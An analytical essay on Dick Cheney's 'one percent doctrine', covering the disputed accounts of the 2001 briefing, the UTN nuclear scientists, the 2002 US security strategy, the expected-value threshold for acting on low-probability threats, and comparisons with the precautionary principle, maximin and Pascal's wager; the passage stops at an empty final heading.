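# The one percent doctrine and acting on low-probability threats of covert capability

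## What Cheney said in 2001 and what the doctrine claims

The one percent doctrine is the rule that a government should respond to a very small chance of a catastrophic hostile capability as if the capability were certain. The name comes from *The One Percent Doctrine*, a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind about American decisions after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Suskind traces the rule to a remark about al-Qaeda and nuclear weapons by Dick Cheney, then US vice president. The remark raises the wider question of how strong the evidence must be before a government acts against a covert capability, meaning a weapon, a weapons programme or some other forbidden project that its owner hides.

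In August 2001, a few weeks before the September 11 attacks, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Afghanistan. According to *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002), the senior of the two, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had worked on the secret centrifuge programme that gave Pakistan its highly enriched uranium, and had designed a reactor that can make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. His colleague, Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, was an expert on nuclear fuels. They had set up a charity, Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), for relief work in Afghanistan. In *At the Center of the Storm*, his 2007 memoir of running the CIA, George Tenet reports that Libya's intelligence chief told a CIA officer that UTN had tried to sell Libya a nuclear weapon.

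In late November 2001 Tenet took all this to the White House. Suskind read his account of the briefing aloud in a television interview, PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney listened, said nothing for a moment, and then gave his answer. If there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get the bomb, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response." He went on: "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence." Then came the line that Suskind makes the most of: "It's about our response." (Preponderance of evidence is the test in most American civil trials, and means only "more likely than not". Cheney was setting aside even that.)

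### Two accounts of one briefing

Suskind was not in the room. In another interview about the book, Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, he said that more than a hundred people across the government had helped him. He named none of them, and he advised listeners not to assume that Tenet was a primary source. Readers therefore cannot trace the sentence to anyone who heard it.

Tenet heard the remark and confirms that Cheney said something of the kind, but his account differs from Suskind's in important ways. Suskind writes that Tenet and a briefer were speaking to Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. Tenet says President Bush was there too. He says Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. The agency's senior analyst on the subject, whom Tenet calls Kevin K., replied that a traditional assessment would be that "they probably do not. But I can't assure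 you they don't." Cheney answered that if there was a one percent chance that they did, "you have to pursue it as if it were true."

Pursuing something is a weaker commitment than treating it as certain, since a spy agency can pursue a lead for months while still doubting it. Tenet's account also has no line dismissing analysis. He complains that others have misinterpreted the remark, and says he is convinced that Cheney did not want officials to ignore contrary evidence or apply the policy to every threat. Tenet is not a neutral witness, since he agreed with Cheney and served in the same administration. Even in defending Cheney, he writes that where terrorists and weapons of mass destruction were concerned, "conventional risk assessments no longer applied", and the government had to rule out any possibility that the terrorists would succeed. The response in Tenet's version is milder than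 in Suskind's, but the threshold for responding is scarcely higher.

The one percent also refers to different things in different accounts. In Suskind's book it is the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda. In Tenet's memoir it is the chance that al-Qaeda already had a bomb. On Democracy Now! Suskind described it as the chance that someone had given such weapons to terrorists. These possibilities were far from equally likely. By November 2001 there was decent evidence that the scientists had offered some help, but very little that al-Qaeda had a working device. Nobody in either account had calculated the figure. Cheney supplied it himself, and it reads best as shorthand for a possibility that nobody could exclude.

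Both men quote Cheney, but neither offers a recording or a note made at the time. It is safe to conclude that he said something close to the famous sentence, but its most extreme words, those about certainty, depend on Suskind's unnamed sources.

### What became of the suspicion

Pakistan had already detained the two scientists on October 23, at American request, but did not press them hard. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported on October 28 that the security agencies had cleared Mahmood and let him go. According to Tenet, later questioning was so deferential that the UTN men went home every evening.

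The day after the White House briefing, Bush sent Tenet to Islamabad. Tenet asked President Pervez Musharraf to investigate UTN more vigorously, look into certain people in the Pakistani military and intelligence services, and take a full inventory of the country's nuclear material. Musharraf was sceptical, saying these were "men hiding in caves", but he agreed. American experts flew in with polygraphs, and confessions followed. Mahmood confirmed the August meeting and admitted that he had shown al-Qaeda's leaders a rough, hand-drawn bomb design. He had told bin Laden that the hard part was getting the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes the explosion. Bin Laden asked what would follow if they already had it. Mahmood could not tell whether the question was hypothetical.

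On December 20, 2001, Bush put UTN and both scientists on the American list of supporters of terrorism. *Ummah Tamir-e-Nau* (Crenshaw and Robinson, 2025) dates the group's end to January 2002.

No bomb was ever found. The terrorism researcher Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found no evidence that al-Qaeda's nuclear quest "ever went beyond the talking stage", and noted that American government analysts had concluded in 2002 that the group had no such weapon. Tenet judges that the CIA and its partners seem to have disrupted UTN early in its dealings with al-Qaeda. A senior Pakistani official had put the chance that the scientists gave nuclear arms to the Taliban at "zero-less than zero". He appears to have been right, but his denial was weak evidence at the time. Albright and Higgins report that another Pakistani official recalled being instructed in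 the mid-1990s to deny to the Americans that Pakistan was developing nuclear weapons, when it had already assembled some.

So the suspicion was only partly true. The scientists had helped al-Qaeda a little, but al-Qaeda did not have the bomb, which was the larger part of the suspicion. The government responded with a flight, an inventory, some polygraphs and a listing. Those steps were appropriate for a serious lead, and they look much more like pursuing one than like acting on a certainty. That favours Tenet's reading, at least for this case. Suskind charges that the rule went on to govern much larger decisions.

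### Three claims in one sentence

In Suskind's wording, Cheney ran together three claims that do not stand or fall together.

One claim is that rare catastrophes deserve attention. Suskind recounts in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that Cheney had spoken earlier in the briefing of a "low-probability, high-impact event" and said the government had to think about such events differently. Hardly anyone disputes this claim. Bergen puts the chance of any terrorist group getting a nuclear device near zero for the foreseeable future, but he still wants governments to watch for scientists who might pass on what they know out of greed or conviction.

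Another of the doctrine's claims is that the threshold for action should be low. Suskind told The American Prospect that it made "mere suspicion" the standard for the use of American power. Whether that is reckless depends on how the power is used. A one percent chance is ample reason to ask Pakistan to count its uranium, but it may be no reason to bomb anyone. A sensible threshold depends on how much would be lost by acting if the suspicion is wrong and how much would be saved if it is right.

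The doctrine's distinctive claim is that a government should respond to a low-probability threat as if it were certain. This does not follow from the other two claims. Suppose an agency has a hundred separate suspicions, each with a one percent chance of being true. About one of them would be real. Investigating all hundred would be a lot of work but reasonable, whereas responding to each as a certainty would mean acting against roughly ninety-nine parties over a capability they do not have.

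Suskind summarises the doctrine as separating analysis from action, but it is hard to see how the separation could ever be complete. Somebody has to judge whether a threat's probability is one in a hundred or one in a million, or else every rumour qualifies, and that judgement is analysis. Officials who must rule out every possibility also have no point at which they may stop. Tenet's memoir illustrates this. He calls the inquiry into UTN an effort "to prove a negative" and considers it as successful as such efforts can be, yet says the CIA still does not know how many other groups like UTN exist.

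### How close official policy came

In September 2002 the Bush administration published a new National Security Strategy. Its chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* starts from the older legal idea that a country may strike first when an attack is imminent. Jurists usually looked for a visible sign, such as an army massing at the border. Weapons that an enemy can hide, deliver secretly and use without warning may give no such sign, so the White House proposed adapting the idea of imminence. It argued that a bigger threat makes waiting more dangerous and strengthens the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack."

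The White House's official strategy goes some way towards Cheney's position, since in both texts the size of the possible harm makes up for gaps in the evidence. But the strategy is about not knowing when and where an enemy will strike, while Cheney's sentence is about not knowing whether the danger exists. The strategy therefore covers a hostile state with known weapons and unknown plans. It takes a generous reading to extend it to a hostile state that may have no weapons at all, which Cheney's sentence does cover.

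The official text also includes limits that the remark does not. The White House wrote of countering a "sufficient threat", said that it would not use force "in all cases", and promised to proceed deliberately, "weighing the consequences of our actions". It also promised more analysis, through better intelligence and a common assessment of the worst threats with allies. The text does not specify a probability.

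It is unclear how much these limits mattered. Nobody defined "sufficient", and the central question in the invasion of Iraq the following March was whether the weapons existed, a doubt the White House had left out. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, criticized the strategy as written. Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* treats it as an expansive doctrine of preventive force, and *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, also from Brookings, argues for keeping preemption as a tool for a narrow, rare class of cases, without a formal doctrine.

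### The terms of the argument

Part of that dispute is over the word "preemptive", which the White House applied to a good deal of preventive action. Preemptive action responds to an attack that a government believes to be imminent. DVIDS's *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, an American military news article from 2002, gives the usual example, Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces that were poised to attack. Preventive action responds to a capability that an enemy might use later, such as by bombing a reactor years before it could yield a weapon.

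A standard of evidence is how strong the evidence must be before a government accuses or acts. Tenet describes two scientifically trained associates of bin Laden whom FBI agents interviewed in Sudan. The agents were deeply suspicious but could not find sufficient grounds to ask for extradition. The same evidence was still strong enough for Tenet to send an officer to try to persuade the men to change sides, but they refused.

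The base rate is how common real violations are before anyone considers a particular piece of evidence. Bergen cites a survey of 172 people whom American prosecutors had indicted or convicted in Islamist terrorism cases since 2001. None of their cases involved the use of a weapon of mass destruction. He also cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had 300 scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars and was interested in buying a warhead from Russia, but never obtained any nuclear material there. Anyone who hears a new rumour of a terrorist bomb ought to start from that record, then ask how much the rumour should change their estimate.

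A false accusation is a charge of violation against a party that is complying. The London "ricin plot" of 2003 is close to an example. The police arrested a group of men for possessing the poison, and the press reported it in the months before the Iraq war. Two years later a government scientist testified that there had never been any ricin and that a test had given a false positive. The court convicted one man of a lesser plot and acquitted the others of the poison conspiracy. A missed violation is a real covert programme that nobody detects, or acts on, in time. Before September 2001 the American assessment was that terrorists were not working on strategic weapons of mass destruction. Tenet calls this "simply wrong", and a witness at a New York trial had described attempts by bin Laden to buy uranium as early as 1993.

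The remaining terms concern artificial intelligence. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run advanced AI, for example a treaty that forbids large training runs outside inspected data centres. No such international cap exists yet. Breakout time is the time a violator needs, once it starts cheating, to gain the forbidden capability. In a hypothetical case where a hidden data centre needs nine months to produce a banned system, the breakout time is nine months. The response window is the time after a violation begins during which others can discover it and still respond effectively. If they need two months to stop the project, they have to discover it within the first seven.

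People who study such limits face Cheney's question because a hidden AI project might give off only weak signs, and governments could run out of time to respond while waiting for stronger ones. If governments act on the weak signs, they will sometimes accuse a country that has complied.

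## At what probability does acting pay?

The action threshold is the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting. A government can calculate it with simple algebra once it has estimated how much it would lose by acting on a false suspicion and how much it would save by acting on a true one.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the covert programme exists. Let F be the cost of acting when there is no programme, counting money, damaged relations and perhaps lives. Let L be the net loss averted by acting when there is one, meaning the damage prevented minus the cost of preventing it. Compared with doing nothing, acting brings a gain of L with probability p and a loss of F with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is therefore

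pL − (1 − p)F

This is zero when p = F/(F + L). Above that probability acting pays on average, and below it acting does not.

If F and L are equal, the threshold is one half, which is the "more likely than not" standard of the civil courts. So the preponderance test that Cheney set aside suits cases in which the two mistakes do about equal harm. The threshold should reasonably be lower when missing a bomb would be far worse than a needless inquiry. It falls to one percent only if L is 99 times F. A government that would lose $1 billion by acting on a false suspicion would need to avert a net loss of $99 billion by acting on a true one.

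Doctors face the same problem when they are unsure whether a patient is ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard solution and credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. If B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not, treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). This simplifies to H/(H + B), the same formula with different letters.

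A simpler version covers actions whose cost, K, is the same whether or not the threat is real. The expected gain from acting is psG − K, where G is the loss the programme would cause if nobody acted and s is the chance that the action prevents that loss. The threshold is therefore K/(sG), which is the general formula with F = K and L = sG − K. The table shows the results for five actions, with G set at 100.

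| Cost K | Chance of success s | Threshold K/(sG) | Gain if the threat is certain | Expected gain at a 1% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 49 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 20% | 80 | −19 |
| 50 | 1 | 50% | 50 | −49 |
| 60 | 0.5 | none (120%) | −10 | −59.5 |

The same suspicion can justify one response but not another, because the threshold depends on the action's cost and its chance of success. Halving the chance of success doubles the threshold. An action that costs a fifth as much as the catastrophe pays only if there is at least a one in five chance that the threat is real, even if the action cannot fail. The action in the last row would not pay even if the programme certainly existed, because it costs 60 and prevents an expected loss of only 50.

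The threshold depends on whose costs a government counts. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds that harm compared with the disease. Governments apply weights too, usually without stating them. If the whole cost of a raid falls on foreigners, and a cabinet counts harm to foreigners at half its value, a cost of 20 becomes 10 and the cabinet will act at a probability of 10 percent instead of 20.

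p and G must also refer to the same event. In Suskind's version, Cheney's one percent was the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, and many steps separate such help from a destroyed city. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) sketches one route, in which a group buys fissile material on the black market, ships it to a safe haven, builds a crude device there, moves it to a capital city and sets it off. If help from scientists would lead to an attack one time in twenty, the loss to set against the one percent is a twentieth of a city, and the threshold for any response is twenty times higher than if an official had used the loss of the whole city.

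### Why "treat it as a certainty" is a different rule

A one percent threshold is correct for some actions. But treating a one percent chance as a certainty is a rule for every action, and it gives the wrong answer when acting itself causes a large loss. In the table row where K, the loss from acting, is 50 and the action is sure to work, an official who assumes the threat is real expects to prevent a loss of 100, for a net gain of 50. At a one percent probability, the action prevents an expected loss of only 1, so the expected result is a net loss of 49.

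An official who treats the threat as certain will accept any cost up to sG, but the limit under the threshold formula is psG. When p is one percent, the official can therefore accept a cost up to a hundred times that limit.

Treating the threat as certain also changes which response looks best. Suppose stopping a real threat is worth 100, and the choice is between a quiet operation that costs 0.2 and works half the time and an assault that costs 40 and always works. If the threat is certain, the assault has the higher expected gain, 60 against 49.8. At a probability of one percent, the quiet operation has an expected gain of 0.3 and the assault an expected loss of 39.

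*The one per cent doctrine* (Bertram, 2008) connected Cheney's rule with the "ticking bomb" argument for torture, which imagines a prisoner who knows where a bomb is hidden. Many people would allow torture in that case only because the story stipulates that the bomb exists and that the prisoner knows where it is. Reviewing Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* for the London Review of Books in 2008, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pointed out that if certain knowledge of these facts would justify torture, then under Cheney's rule a small chance of them justifies it too.

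Waldron also noticed that the rule, by assuming the answer, leaves no reason to go on gathering evidence. He sums this up as "No further questions." Yet evidence can be worth a lot when the response is costly. In the example where acting costs 50, suppose the government can first carry out a perfectly reliable inspection for 0.3, and acts only if it finds something. It then has a one percent chance of gaining 50, which is worth 0.5, minus the 0.3 for the inspection. Inspecting first therefore turns an expected loss of 49 into an expected gain of 0.2.

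Real inspections sometimes give wrong results, and some carry risks of their own. Pauker and Kassirer allowed for both in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where they derived one threshold for ordering a test and another for treating without testing.

### Where the one percent comes from

The arithmetic so far takes p as given, but analysts have to estimate it. Downes and Hobbs describe two ways to do this. Analysts can count how often something has happened, as insurers do with crashes by young male drivers. Where there are too few cases for that, they can state a degree of belief based on experience. Nuclear terrorism has no record of attacks, so its probabilities are degrees of belief. Two analysts can each be consistent and still disagree, and no calculation can show that either must change their estimate.

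Downes and Hobbs found expert estimates of the annual probability of a nuclear terrorist attack ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. They conclude that nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk.

The top of that range looks too high. The source cited for it is a 2004 book by the political scientist Graham Allison, but the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, read the same book as giving about 50 percent over ten years. That is roughly 7 percent a year, still about 200 million times the lowest estimate. Matthew Bunn calculated a probability between the extremes, just over 3 percent a year, according to the weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2007). John Mueller, the best-known sceptic, calls the likelihood that terrorists will come up with an atomic bomb "vanishingly small", as quoted in a Belfer Center reply to the sceptics.

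All these figures are for an attack by any group, so they can serve only as a base rate for a particular lead. If the base rate is this uncertain, the final estimate of one percent will be too.

An agency would need a track record to tell a one percent suspicion from a one in ten thousand suspicion. Even if its analysts were right to label 100 suspicions "one percent", all 100 would turn out to be false 37 percent of the time, so that result would prove little. The agency would need about 300 such suspicions, all resolved and all false, to say with reasonable confidence that "one percent" was too high. No government has 300 comparable cases of suspected nuclear help to terrorists. Ordinary language doesn't make the distinction either, since "remote", the lowest term American intelligence has recommended for its estimates, could cover either figure.

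If G is 100 and the action is sure to work, a one percent chance justifies a cost of up to 1, but a one in ten thousand chance justifies a cost of only up to 0.01.

Still, being unable to tell the two figures apart is no reason to treat the threat as impossible. An official who thinks them equally likely should act on their average, about half of one percent. The higher figure accounts for almost all of that average, so doubt about an estimate can justify more concern, but it never justifies treating the threat as certain.

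Officials can also use the formula without naming a probability, by working out the threshold first and then asking whether anyone believes the evidence reaches it. If a proposed strike is worthwhile only above 20 percent and its keenest supporters talk of a one percent chance, their own estimate is too low to justify it. The method helps much less when the threshold is one in a thousand, because nobody can estimate probabilities that small. Officials can also abuse it, because raising G from 100 to 10,000 cuts the threshold for every action by a factor of a hundred, and estimates of the worst possible harm are often as uncertain as estimates of its probability. Arms Control Wonk quotes Bunn's more modest claim that his own model serves to "make explicit the assumptions" behind a judgement. Downes and Hobbs likewise want analysts to use such models to find out where experts disagree.

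### Many small threats, one budget

A government always faces more than one low-probability threat. It has a limited number of analysts, inspectors and aircraft, and can ask only so many favours of its allies, so whatever it uses to pursue one suspicion is unavailable for others.

Treating every threat as certain discards the probabilities that a government needs to rank them. Suppose threat A has a 40 percent chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100, while threat B has a one percent chance and would cause a loss of 120. Stopping either would cost 10, and the government has only 10 to spend. If it treats both as certain, it will stop B first because B would cause the larger loss. But after subtracting the 10 spent, stopping A has an expected gain of 30, while stopping B has an expected loss of 8.8.

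The threshold is also higher when inspectors are scarce. If the inspectors on a new case could prevent three dollars of expected harm elsewhere for every dollar spent on them, their real cost is three times the budgeted amount. An inquiry that seemed worthwhile at a probability of one percent is then worthwhile only at three percent or higher.

Waldron retells a case from Suskind's book in which American officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding target coordinates in the pixels of electronic images. Because of this suspicion, soldiers flooded Grand Central Station at various times in 2003, and the public alert level repeatedly rose from yellow to orange. Waldron says the suspicion had little or no basis. He compares the security agencies to a man who sees threatening patterns everywhere and has no way to set priorities.

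Meanwhile, the administration neglected some better-founded precautions. In *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum*, the blogger Anonymous Liberal (2006) found the doctrine reasonable enough but objected that the administration had applied it selectively. More than four years after Cheney's remark, inspectors were still checking only a small share of the shipping containers entering American ports, which the blogger considered the most likely way for a bomb to enter the country. The administration had also failed to prepare for a hurricane that experts had long expected to breach the levees at New Orleans. The criticism is fair, but applying the rule consistently would have been worse, since nobody can respond to every one percent threat as a certainty.

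Ranking threats by expected gain works when each response is small, but it can fail when the responses are large enough to make a whole society poorer. Martin and Pindyck show this with an example in which two catastrophes are sure to happen at some future date, and each will halve consumption. A society can prevent either one by giving up 35 percent of its consumption, now and later. Considered separately, each is worth preventing, because people would give up as much as 40 percent to avoid it.

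Martin and Pindyck score the outcomes on a welfare scale where a number closer to zero is better. Preventing neither catastrophe scores −5, preventing both scores −4.73, and preventing just one scores −4.62. Paying to prevent one leaves the society poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. It would then give up only 33 percent to prevent the other, which costs 35 percent.

This example also partly supports the doctrine. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up 33 percent to prevent it, so a second danger makes preventing the first more worthwhile. But this does not mean a society should prevent both. The result matters for wars, national mobilisations and very large numbers of small responses, but it hardly matters for a single inquiry.

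Martin and Pindyck then put what they call speculative numbers on seven dangers, from pandemics to earthquakes. They assumed that a nuclear terrorist attack would come about four times a century and that preventing it would cost 3 percent of national output, mostly for inspecting every container and increasing surveillance. Nuclear terrorism was worth averting under both of the main settings they tried for society's aversion to risk. However, this result depends on their attack rate, which averages Allison's estimate with another expert's that is about one-fourteenth as large. With the lower estimate alone, the benefit of averting nuclear terrorism in the same model is no more than half the cost under either setting.

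*Hardly Existential* (Mueller and Stewart, 2010) instead applies the criteria that regulators in many countries use for other hazards, and finds the risk from terrorism low enough to count as "acceptable". This is a useful check on spending against ordinary attacks. It is less convincing for a nuclear attack, because past attacks, none of them nuclear, are little guide to how bad one would be.

### What the doctrine gets right

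The best defence of Cheney is that he was instructing a bureaucracy that had been too ready to treat "unlikely" as "no". On this reading, he exaggerated on purpose because officials who are told that a threat has a one percent chance of being real will take no action.

There is good evidence that officials are too confident when they rule things out. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chance that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, and those they called a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time. When they claimed to be certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

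These figures do not mean that a one percent suspicion should be treated as a 12 percent one. The officials were answering a quick questionnaire, without agency files or colleagues to consult. Many of the questions also came in opposite pairs, so half of those statements had to be true, while secret deals over nuclear weapons are much rarer. Analysts with more time can make the opposite error. The same article cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident, which suggests that the things they called unlikely happened even less often than they said.

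The survey also found that officials were worse at judging statements they believed than statements they doubted. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time. Different officials answered opposite versions of a question, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the reverse, and the two average probabilities, which should have added up to 100 percent, came to 110. Just being asked about a possibility seems to make people more likely to believe it. Cheney's rule would make that bias worse, because it fixes attention on one frightening possibility and tells everyone to assume it is true.

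In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their judgements improved significantly, almost entirely because they became more cautious. The article advises officials who think something is unlikely to put the chance closer to 40 percent than to 10. That is sensible for questions like those in the survey but far too high for a rumour about a bomb. Still, anyone inclined to call such a threat "impossible" would be right to raise their estimate.

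The threshold formula preserves much of this defence. It allows a government to act on a suspicion that is probably false, and it does not justify treating a one percent chance as zero. If a nuclear attack on a city would cause $1 trillion in damage, a one percent chance of it justifies spending up to $10 billion on a response that is sure to prevent it. Treating the same chance as a certainty would justify spending up to $1 trillion.

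## Precaution, worst cases and harm on both sides

People who defend or attack the one percent doctrine often confuse it with one of four similar ideas: the precautionary principle, maximin, probability neglect and Pascal's wager. The differences are easiest to see in an invented case.

Suppose a government hears that a neighbouring country is breeding a germ weapon in a hidden laboratory. Its analysts put the chance that the laboratory exists at one percent. The government can wait, demand an inspection or bomb the site. If the laboratory exists, waiting will lead to 100,000 deaths, an inspection will come too late to prevent 20,000 of those deaths, and bombing will kill 5,000 people. If it does not exist, waiting will lead to no deaths, an inspection will lead to border clashes that kill 100 people, and bombing will start a war that kills 30,000, because the neighbour's allies would fight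 for an innocent country but not for one caught with a germ weapon.

| Action | Deaths if the laboratory exists | Deaths if it does not | Worst outcome | Expected deaths at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Inspect | 20,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 299 |
| Bomb | 5,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 29,750 |

An official who compares expected deaths, as the threshold formula requires, would inspect here and at any other probability between about one in 800 and two in three that the laboratory exists. The official would wait below that range and bomb above it. An official who follows Cheney's rule would consider only the deaths if the laboratory exists, and would therefore bomb it.

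### Four ideas that resemble the doctrine

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Under its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which Boyer-Kassem quotes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it has no condition about cost. Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity* attacks the most extreme version, which demands action against an unacceptable disaster at any cost, however uncertain the disaster is.

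Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), showed that all such versions have the same three parts: a damage condition (how bad the harm must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a remedy. In Cheney's rule, the damage is a catastrophic hostile capability, the knowledge condition is a one percent chance, and the remedy is whatever the government would do if it were certain. The Rio wording also has a lenient knowledge condition, but its remedy has to be worth the cost. In the laboratory case, the Rio wording supports an inspection, while the "at any cost" version supports bombing.

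In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) argue that the 2002 National Security Strategy amounted to adopting the precautionary principle against terrorism. They acknowledge Olivier Godard's objection that more sophisticated versions of the principle require proportionate measures and a comparison of costs and benefits. They answer that the strategy matches the more aggressive versions, which require neither.

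The aggressive versions also shift the burden of proof. A company has to show that its chemical is safe, and by the same logic a suspected country has to show that it has no weapon. This makes some sense, since the company and the country each know most about their own activities. But a country wrongly suspected of having a secret laboratory has nothing to surrender, whereas a company that cannot prove its product safe can withdraw it. Stern and Wiener describe this problem in Iraq's case, where admitting to some weapons would have raised suspicions of more, and denying everything would have looked like stonewalling. Shifting the burden is still milder than Cheney's rule, because the accused can, at least in theory, clear itself.

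Maximin is the decision-theory rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in the table are 100,000 deaths from waiting, 20,000 from inspecting and 30,000 from bombing, so an official who follows maximin would inspect. Cheney's rule leads to bombing because, unlike maximin, it ignores the 30,000 people bombing would kill if the laboratory did not exist.

Maximin also has a weakness, because it ignores probability. Suppose analysts raise their estimate of the deaths from inspecting, if the laboratory exists, from 20,000 to 31,000. The expected deaths from inspecting rise only from 299 to 409, but bombing now has the least deadly worst case, so the official switches to bombing, with 29,750 expected deaths. The official would make the same switch even if the chance of a laboratory were one in a million.

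Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, defines probability neglect as a tendency to disregard the small probability of a harm when the harm arouses strong emotion. In one experiment he cites, people demanded the same price to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of the shock was 1 percent or 100 percent. In another, people who had read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove a risk ten times as large.

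People in the shock experiment treated a one percent chance much as Cheney proposed, pricing it as if it were a certainty. But they did so without noticing, whereas Cheney named the probability and deliberately set it aside. Their situation also differed from that of a cabinet, which has advisers and some time to think. In the laboratory case, a minister prone to probability neglect might read a graphic account of the disease and approve the same response whether the analysts' figure was one percent or one in ten thousand. If the graphic account were of the war instead, the same minister might refuse to act even on strong evidence.

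Probability neglect matters more than usual in this field because terrorists exploit it. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, says they show a working knowledge of it, producing public fear that can far exceed the expected harm. But Stern and Wiener note that the public also tends to underrate rare catastrophes until one happens, and to overrate them afterwards. In an essay on worst cases in The New Republic, Sunstein recommends using this psychology deliberately, by reminding people of real disasters when they would otherwise take no precautions. That would fit the defence that Cheney exaggerated on purpose, though few officials in Washington probably needed such reminders after September 11.

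Pascal's wager is the argument that a person should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is finite. An infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite sacrifice. In the laboratory case, if the germ could end the human species and an official counted that as an infinite loss, the same reasoning would require the official to act on a rumour with a one in a billion chance of being true. Cheney's rule would not require this, because its threshold is one percent.

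The infinite loss also makes it impossible to choose a response by expected loss. Waiting, inspecting and bombing all leave some chance of extinction, so each has an infinite expected loss. The official could still choose whichever made extinction least likely, but that means comparing probabilities after all.

### The symmetry objection

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. As the essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* puts it, many religions promise an eternity of bliss, so the argument for joining one is equally an argument for joining another. Manson used the same objection against what he calls the catastrophe principle, a version of the precautionary principle that requires action whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Cutting fossil fuel use might prevent a climate catastrophe, but it might also cause an economic collapse that leads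 to nuclear war, so the principle both requires the cut and forbids it.

Applied to the one percent doctrine, the objection runs as follows:

1. A government must respond to any catastrophe that has at least a one percent chance of happening as if it were certain to happen.
2. If the government leaves the laboratory alone, there is at least a one percent chance of a catastrophic epidemic.
3. Therefore the government must bomb the laboratory, which is the surest way to prevent the epidemic.
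4. If the government bombs, there is at least a one percent chance of a catastrophic war.
5. Therefore the government must not bomb.
6. No government can both bomb and not bomb, so the rule contradicts itself.

Inspecting still leaves a one percent chance of 20,000 deaths, so a government that applied the rule to every option would have to reject all three.

The argument is valid, so a defender has to reject a premise. The claim about war is hard to deny if the response is bombing, but easy to deny if it is a quiet inquiry. The claim is also stronger than Manson needed, since imagining a war does not show that its chance is one percent. The opening premise is easier to reject. Cheney was talking about what enemies might do, not about disasters that an American response might cause. If the rule applies only to hostile capabilities, it no longer contradicts itself.

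But then the doctrine needs a reason for ignoring the other deaths, and it is hard to think of a good one. People killed in an unnecessary war lose as much as people killed by a germ. If responsibility matters, it counts against the doctrine, since most people hold a government more responsible for those it kills than for those it fails to save.

The restricted rule also creates a problem when two governments adopt it. The neighbour can see a more than one percent chance of an attack on its territory, so under the same rule it must treat the attack as certain and strike first. Stern and Wiener quote a United Nations panel that made the general point in 2004: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." They also quote the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who warned that a nation acting on vague suspicions risked "becoming itself the aggressor".

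The security expert Bruce Schneier makes the same complaint in plainer terms in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). He defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, which is nearly Cheney's rule. One of his objections is that it can support any position or its opposite, and he calls it "a cheap trick to justify what you already believe". When volcanic ash from Iceland spread in 2010, officials risked a crash if they let planes fly and the deaths of patients waiting for transplant organs if they grounded them.

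Political support for precaution has varied with the threat. The Bush administration made the precautionary case for war but opposed precaution on climate change and genetically modified food, and its chief regulatory official called the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn". Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, asked the UN for "new and definite findings and facts" before any war, although European Greens resisted similar demands for proof about food and the environment. Stern and Wiener, who collected these examples, expected their argument to make all sides uncomfortable. In *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism*, Sunstein (2016) found the same pattern in arguments about surveillance, where one side invokes precaution against attacks, the other invokes it against the loss of privacy, and each considers only some of the risks.

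### Replies to the objection

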